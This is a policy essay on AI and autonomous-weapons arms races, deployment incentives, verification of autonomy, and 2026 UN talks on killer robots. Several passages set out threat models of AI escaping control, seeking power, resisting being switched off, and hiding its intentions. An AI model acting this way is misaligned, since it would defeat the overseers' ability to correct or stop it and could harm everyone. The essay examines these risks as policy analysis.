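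The committee's decision is plausible because each member can take the danger seriously and still believe that the system is probably safe and that China's would be worse. The company also already uses the system internally, so the committee would have to give up something it relies on. The Pentagon took more than six months to move most of its classified work off Claude, even though it had good alternatives.

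But a story can't be evidence of what a real committee would do. Kokotajlo and his colleagues chose the two-month lead and made the evidence ambiguous. The fictional committee might have stopped if the lead had been longer or the evidence clearer. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in 2026, although they were under less pressure than that committee.

### Why racing could be against a state's own interest

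Unlike a drone that hits the wrong truck, a very capable system that escaped control would also harm the state that deployed it. Sharing the harm made little difference by itself in the earlier calculation, but this harm could be far larger.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rest their case on three premises:

1. Racing makes a catastrophe much more likely.
2. Winning is worth less than supporters of racing think.
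3. Other policies offer most of the benefits with much less risk.

They support the first premise by arguing that a race would speed up military AI and leave leaders less time to decide in a nuclear crisis. They add that it would leave less time and money for alignment research, and that secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to debate the dangers. For systems that might escape control, the effect on alignment research matters most. This reason assumes that safety work needs time that developers would have without a race, which is likely but hard to measure. Some alignment research also makes models more useful, so companies have reasons to do it even in a race.

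The second premise is that the winner could dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this, partly because spies might steal the winner's technology. Nobody has built AGI, so this premise is much less certain than a similar claim about targeting software.

The third premise depends on whether rivals would cooperate or could deter one another from racing. Even without an agreement, a state can do safety research and share it, since it gains if its rival's systems stay under control. For much the same reason, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing research reduces the danger but doesn't remove a state's fear of falling behind.

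Rendall and his two co-authors, who include Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, address the United States and China more directly. They are concerned with artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Their case has four premises:

1. The United States might lose the race.
2. The race could start a war.
3. Humanity could lose control of the winning system.
4. China doesn't yet appear to be racing to superintelligence.

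The possibility of losing is a weak reason not to race, because a state that holds back might lose too. It mainly undermines the argument of leaders who justify the risks by assuming they will win.

The risk of war is more serious. Rendall and colleagues think leaders might automate nuclear decisions, misjudge a rival's AI, or strike first because they fear that a rival will soon be able to destroy their missiles. They concede that the United States and China are unlikely to attack each other's data centres, since both have nuclear weapons and their leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. But a leader who is told that those forces are vulnerable could still panic in a crisis.

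Rendall and colleagues base their premise about loss of control on the claim that AGI is faster and easier to build if developers ignore safety. An AI with almost any goal might also resist being switched off, because it couldn't achieve that goal afterwards. They cite a survey in which 40% of AI researchers gave at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though an AI could seek power without managing to take it. They also quote a review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI is a large threat to human survival or that it is no threat at all.

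The premise that China isn't racing is the easiest to overturn. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and note that China's public statements and behaviour don't suggest it wants to reach superintelligence first. But a secret programme could look the same from outside. If China did start racing, their warning against provoking it would be much weaker, but the danger of losing control of AI would remain.

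Some people want to race because they worry about misalignment. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could use some of it to work on safety. This makes sense if the leader would slow down. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might attack before the United States got that far, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned. The June memorandum partly addresses the second point by requiring systems to be steerable and controllable, but it doesn't commit the government to giving up any of its lead.

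### Why leaders might deploy anyway

A danger to everyone restrains leaders only if they believe in it. Suppose researchers warn of a 20% chance that a system will escape control, but a president thinks there is only a 10% chance that they are right and otherwise sees no danger. The president then acts on a risk of 2%. In the earlier example, a state facing a risk below 2% gained by deploying regardless of what its rival did. A few reassuring tests could bring the president's estimate below that threshold, so a leader need not be reckless to deploy.

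Leaders might also accept the risk knowingly. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and think officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. The Cold War only partly supports this, since leaders who risked nuclear war could still hope to stop a crisis before it went too far. Leaders today might have no such chance with an AI system that hid its intentions.

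Finally, leaders may expect the rival to run its system anyway. Holding back would then remove only part of the danger and might leave the rival in charge. This reasoning works only if the rival has a fair chance of controlling its system, since a system that escaped would give the rival no lead.

The most important fact is then whether the rival would run the risky system, and leaders may know little about that. Kokotajlo and his colleagues could decide that DeepCent was two months behind because they were writing a fictional scenario, AI 2027. A real committee would have to rely on intelligence estimates, which could be as wrong as those behind the missile gap.

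## Whether agreements can remove the pressure to deploy

If two rivals agree to hold back risky systems and each can verify that the other is complying, their leaders depend less on intelligence estimates. Such an agreement would weaken two premises of the arms-race argument: that the rival will deploy a similar system, and that no safer course is available in time. A government that trusts the agreement can wait without falling behind.

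### What an agreement has to do

The two sides have to define the forbidden act clearly enough that both would recognise a breach, and each must be able to detect one soon enough to respond. Both must also do better by keeping the agreement than by breaking it, because no court can make a great power comply.

Early detection helps because a state that discovers cheating can deploy its own system before it falls far behind. In the earlier assurance game, where each system had a 5% chance of a failure that harmed both sides, a state did better to wait only if it put the chance of its rival deploying below about 16%. That assumed the state never responded. Suppose instead that it matches the rival after a share t of the period, and that losses build up evenly. A state that waits then expects to lose q × (25t + 9.75 × (1 − t)), while one that deploys at once expects to lose 3 × (1 − q) + 9.75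 × q. Waiting is better when

q < 3 ÷ (3 + 15.25t)

| Share of the period before the state matches the rival | Waiting is better if the chance of the rival deploying is below |
|---|---|
| All of it | 16% |
| Half | 28% |
| A quarter | 44% |
| A tenth | 66% |

Monitoring can also make cheating unattractive. At a 1% chance of failure, a state gains 1 by deploying alone, but each side loses about 2 if both deploy. A state that cheats therefore ends up worse off if its rival detects the cheating and deploys too within the first two-thirds of the period.

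These figures assume that the state can match its rival as soon as it detects the breach. That is realistic for software, but only if the state has already built and tested an autonomous mode. A rival that learns about that mode may doubt that the state ever meant to hold back.

### Why autonomy is hard to check

A drone might find vehicles, show them to its operator and wait for approval before it attacks. An engineer could remove the approval step from the software and load the new version onto a thousand drones overnight. The camera, processor and warhead would stay the same, so an inspector who examined the drones the next day might not notice the change.

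Inspectors could ask to read the software, but an enemy who reads it may learn how to fool it. Turkey said in September 2026 that the experts' report should not be taken to require the sharing of source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript.

A digital fingerprint would reveal less. This is a short code calculated from a program, and it changes if anyone alters the program. A state could register the fingerprint of its approved software and let inspectors compare it with the software on a random sample of drones. But someone would still have to confirm that the approved version waits for an operator. The owner could also load a different version after the inspectors leave, or build drones that report the old fingerprint whatever software they are running.

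Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who favour a ban, suggested checking attacks instead of weapons. Under their 2013 proposal, a state would record the video and the operator's commands for each attack and keep the recording secret, but give an international body a digital fingerprint of it. If someone later questioned the attack, the state could release the recording and use the fingerprint to prove that nobody had altered it. This would help a state prove its innocence, but it would work less well against a state that cheats, which could leave an attack out of the records or claim that the enemy had destroyed them.

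Battlefield evidence is ambiguous too. If 500 drones hit moving vehicles under heavy jamming, people probably didn't steer them all the way to their targets. But a pilot may have marked each target a few seconds before losing the link, which would make the drones semi-autonomous. Anews notes that public information doesn't always show how much people were involved in an attack.

Some limits on general-purpose AI might be easier to monitor. Training the most capable models takes large data centres, and satellites can see their buildings and power supplies. Two states could agree to cap the computing power used to train any one model and let inspectors check the largest sites. The states would still have to work out what the chips were doing, and a cap would no longer work if developers learned to train dangerous models with far less computing power.

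### A ban that held and a ban that failed

In 1995 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. A Chinese company had already shown such a weapon at arms fairs, and the United States was developing lasers that could damage eyes. The ban has no inspectors, yet no army is known to have adopted blinding lasers as a regular weapon since.

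Armies gave up little by accepting the ban on blinding lasers. They had other ways to disable soldiers, and they could keep lasers that measure distances, guide bombs or dazzle people temporarily. They also agreed before anyone depended on the weapon. The line between banned and permitted lasers was never very sharp, since a laser meant to dazzle can blind someone at close range. The ban has probably lasted because few commanders want to use blinding lasers.

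The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, some of them in institutes that also did civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and it was only in 1992 that Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military was responsible.

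The United States had ended its own biological weapons programme in 1969, so this rival did go ahead even though the other side had stopped. But American leaders lost little as a result, because they had nuclear weapons and didn't think they needed biological ones as well.

Autonomous weapons, like germ weapons, are easy to hide among legitimate work. Unlike blinding lasers, they are also very useful, particularly when jamming cuts them off from human operators. A state that kept to a ban while its rival cheated could lose battles, so it would need better monitoring than the agreements on germ weapons and blinding lasers provide.

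### The experts' text of September 2026

The group of experts that adopted its report on 4 September had a mandate to agree on the "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether it would be a treaty. Robert in den Bosch, the group's Dutch chair, summarised the agreed text a week later, according to an automatic transcript of the preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text defines the weapons by what they can do and affirms that the law of war applies to them. It requires human judgment and control, and it lists ways to reduce risk over a weapon's life, on the principle that people must be able to understand the weapon's use and likely effects. It also covers responsibility when things go wrong.

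A definition based on capability helps with the problem of overnight software updates, but it also covers many air defences that armed forces already own and won't give up. The rules therefore mostly have to limit how people use the weapons, which is harder for outsiders to check than whether a country has them.

States that wanted weaker rules removed several provisions. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among those that insisted on changes. The final version leaves out the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, and any reference to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. In late August, the ICRC had called the requirements for predictability and reliability essential. These requirements also bear most directly on whether a state may field a system it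 doesn't trust.

The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS contained a paragraph against making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that states couldn't use lawfully, but the chair later removed it. He explained on 3 September that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal. Without such a paragraph, a state that sees a rival stockpiling weapons that neither could use lawfully may feel it has to do the same.

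Other states and the ICRC wanted the text to go further. The ICRC had asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and wanted to limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The group made neither proposal a rule.

The states are still far apart. Russia's delegate, for example, told the preparatory meeting that existing law is enough, that autonomous weapons can reduce harm, and that each state should decide what form human control takes. If every state sets its own standard, no one can identify a breach.

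### The vote in New York and the conference in Geneva

In October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). The vote took place in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, where all members can vote on disarmament, and the full Assembly usually votes on the committee's resolutions in December. Support has grown little since 2024, when Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 161 votes for that year's resolution.

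General Assembly resolutions aren't binding, and the Convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a treaty there. The previous Review Conference failed to open negotiations in 2021, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots blamed a minority of states, including the United States and Russia.

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until the early hours of the 21st. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had already proposed negotiating binding rules, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. About 100 countries wanted such rules. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States proposed five years of talks on voluntary guidelines, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026). Russia's objections to the rules of procedure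 also forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

The members compromised by giving a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a treaty was still possible. The ICRC said states had missed an opportunity. The new mandate goes slightly further than the old one because the group must now draft an instrument, not just its elements. But the states that weakened the September text can also block the next one.

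The talks give mixed evidence about whether rivals will deploy regardless of what others do. Ukraine, which has as much reason as any country to let drones act alone, was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, according to a Ukrainian summary of The Guardian's report. China, the rival that most worries American planners, did not vote against the October resolution and told the preparatory meeting that it supports developing rules. That position may commit China to little. In a 2022 paper it proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which had to meet several conditions at once, including that nobody could stop them after launch, and hardly any army wants such a weapon. Still, while their own government votes against negotiations, American officials can't fairly cite a Chinese refusal to negotiate as a reason to rush.

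### Nuclear weapons and the line to Beijing

The United States and China have agreed on one limit, that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed this when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024.

The Lima statement is not a treaty and provides for no checks on compliance. It doesn't need many, because neither leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war, and a breach by one would give the other no reason to do the same. But the statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the software that may sort warnings for a president. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France made a broader promise to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. Extending the Lima statement to cover warnings would be more useful than repeating it.

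In September 2026 the United States and China announced an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither by itself limits any AI system. Such a channel could have helped in the spring, when US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake. American officials could have asked Beijing about the cargo, though they might not have believed the answer without an inspection.

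A hotline also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The better test of the new channel will be whether officials use it during a dispute, when admitting a mistake is embarrassing and may show the other side how their software fails.

### What sceptics of a treaty get right

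Sceptics say that states will cheat, and the Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a great power can cheat for years. They also expect that a treaty would, in practice, exempt the countries that matter most. Supporters of a ban could negotiate among themselves outside the Convention, an option that some observers and former military officials want states to consider, according to Reuters. The resulting treaty could be stronger, but Russia and the United States would probably not join.

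The ban on anti-personnel mines is a discouraging precedent. Its supporters went outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and concluded a separate treaty in 1997, which Russia never joined. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided that the ban had become too dangerous to keep, and withdrew. The treaty had restrained them for years, but only until they came to fear a neighbour that hadn't joined it.

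Armed groups and criminals wouldn't sign an agreement, and Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that some autonomous weapons are easy to buy or even to build. Some of these groups would therefore probably get banned weapons anyway. That gives a great power little reason to rush, because a gang with self-guiding drones can kill people but can't take a lead that threatens the United States or China. Rules on selling and transferring weapons might keep some of the better ones away from such groups, and Armenia regretted that the September text didn't address transfers.

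### Measures that need less trust

The sceptics' objections are strongest against a general ban, where one side could lose a war by complying, and weaker against measures that help a state even if its rival behaves badly.

In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on how to behave when their ships met at sea. The agreement barred captains from simulating attacks on each other's ships, and the two navies met every year to discuss complaints. It needed no inspections because each crew could see what the other ship was doing. *AI and International Stability* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2021) suggests a similar agreement for autonomous systems. An uncrewed boat could, for instance, keep a set distance from foreign warships and signal when it is operating by itself. Foreign crews could measure the distance themselves, although a state could still send a false signal.

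Shared test standards also require little trust. The United States and China could agree on how to test whether a system still obeys a stop command when its radio link is poor, and each could keep its results secret. Each would learn more about its own failures. If both found that failure was more likely than they had thought, both might prefer to wait, even if neither believed the other's promises. China could cheat by skipping the tests, but it would then be fielding a weapon it didn't understand. A failure could harm both countries, which is why sharing the test methods is worth more than keeping them secret.

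These measures leave most of the military pressure in place. A drone unit under jamming would still have reason not to wait for an operator, and an admiral would still have no assurance that the enemy's targeting software is slower than his own. But the measures weaken the claim that no safer course is available in time, because a government can begin most of them before any treaty exists. It could start by testing its own systems, which it can do without anyone else's agreement.
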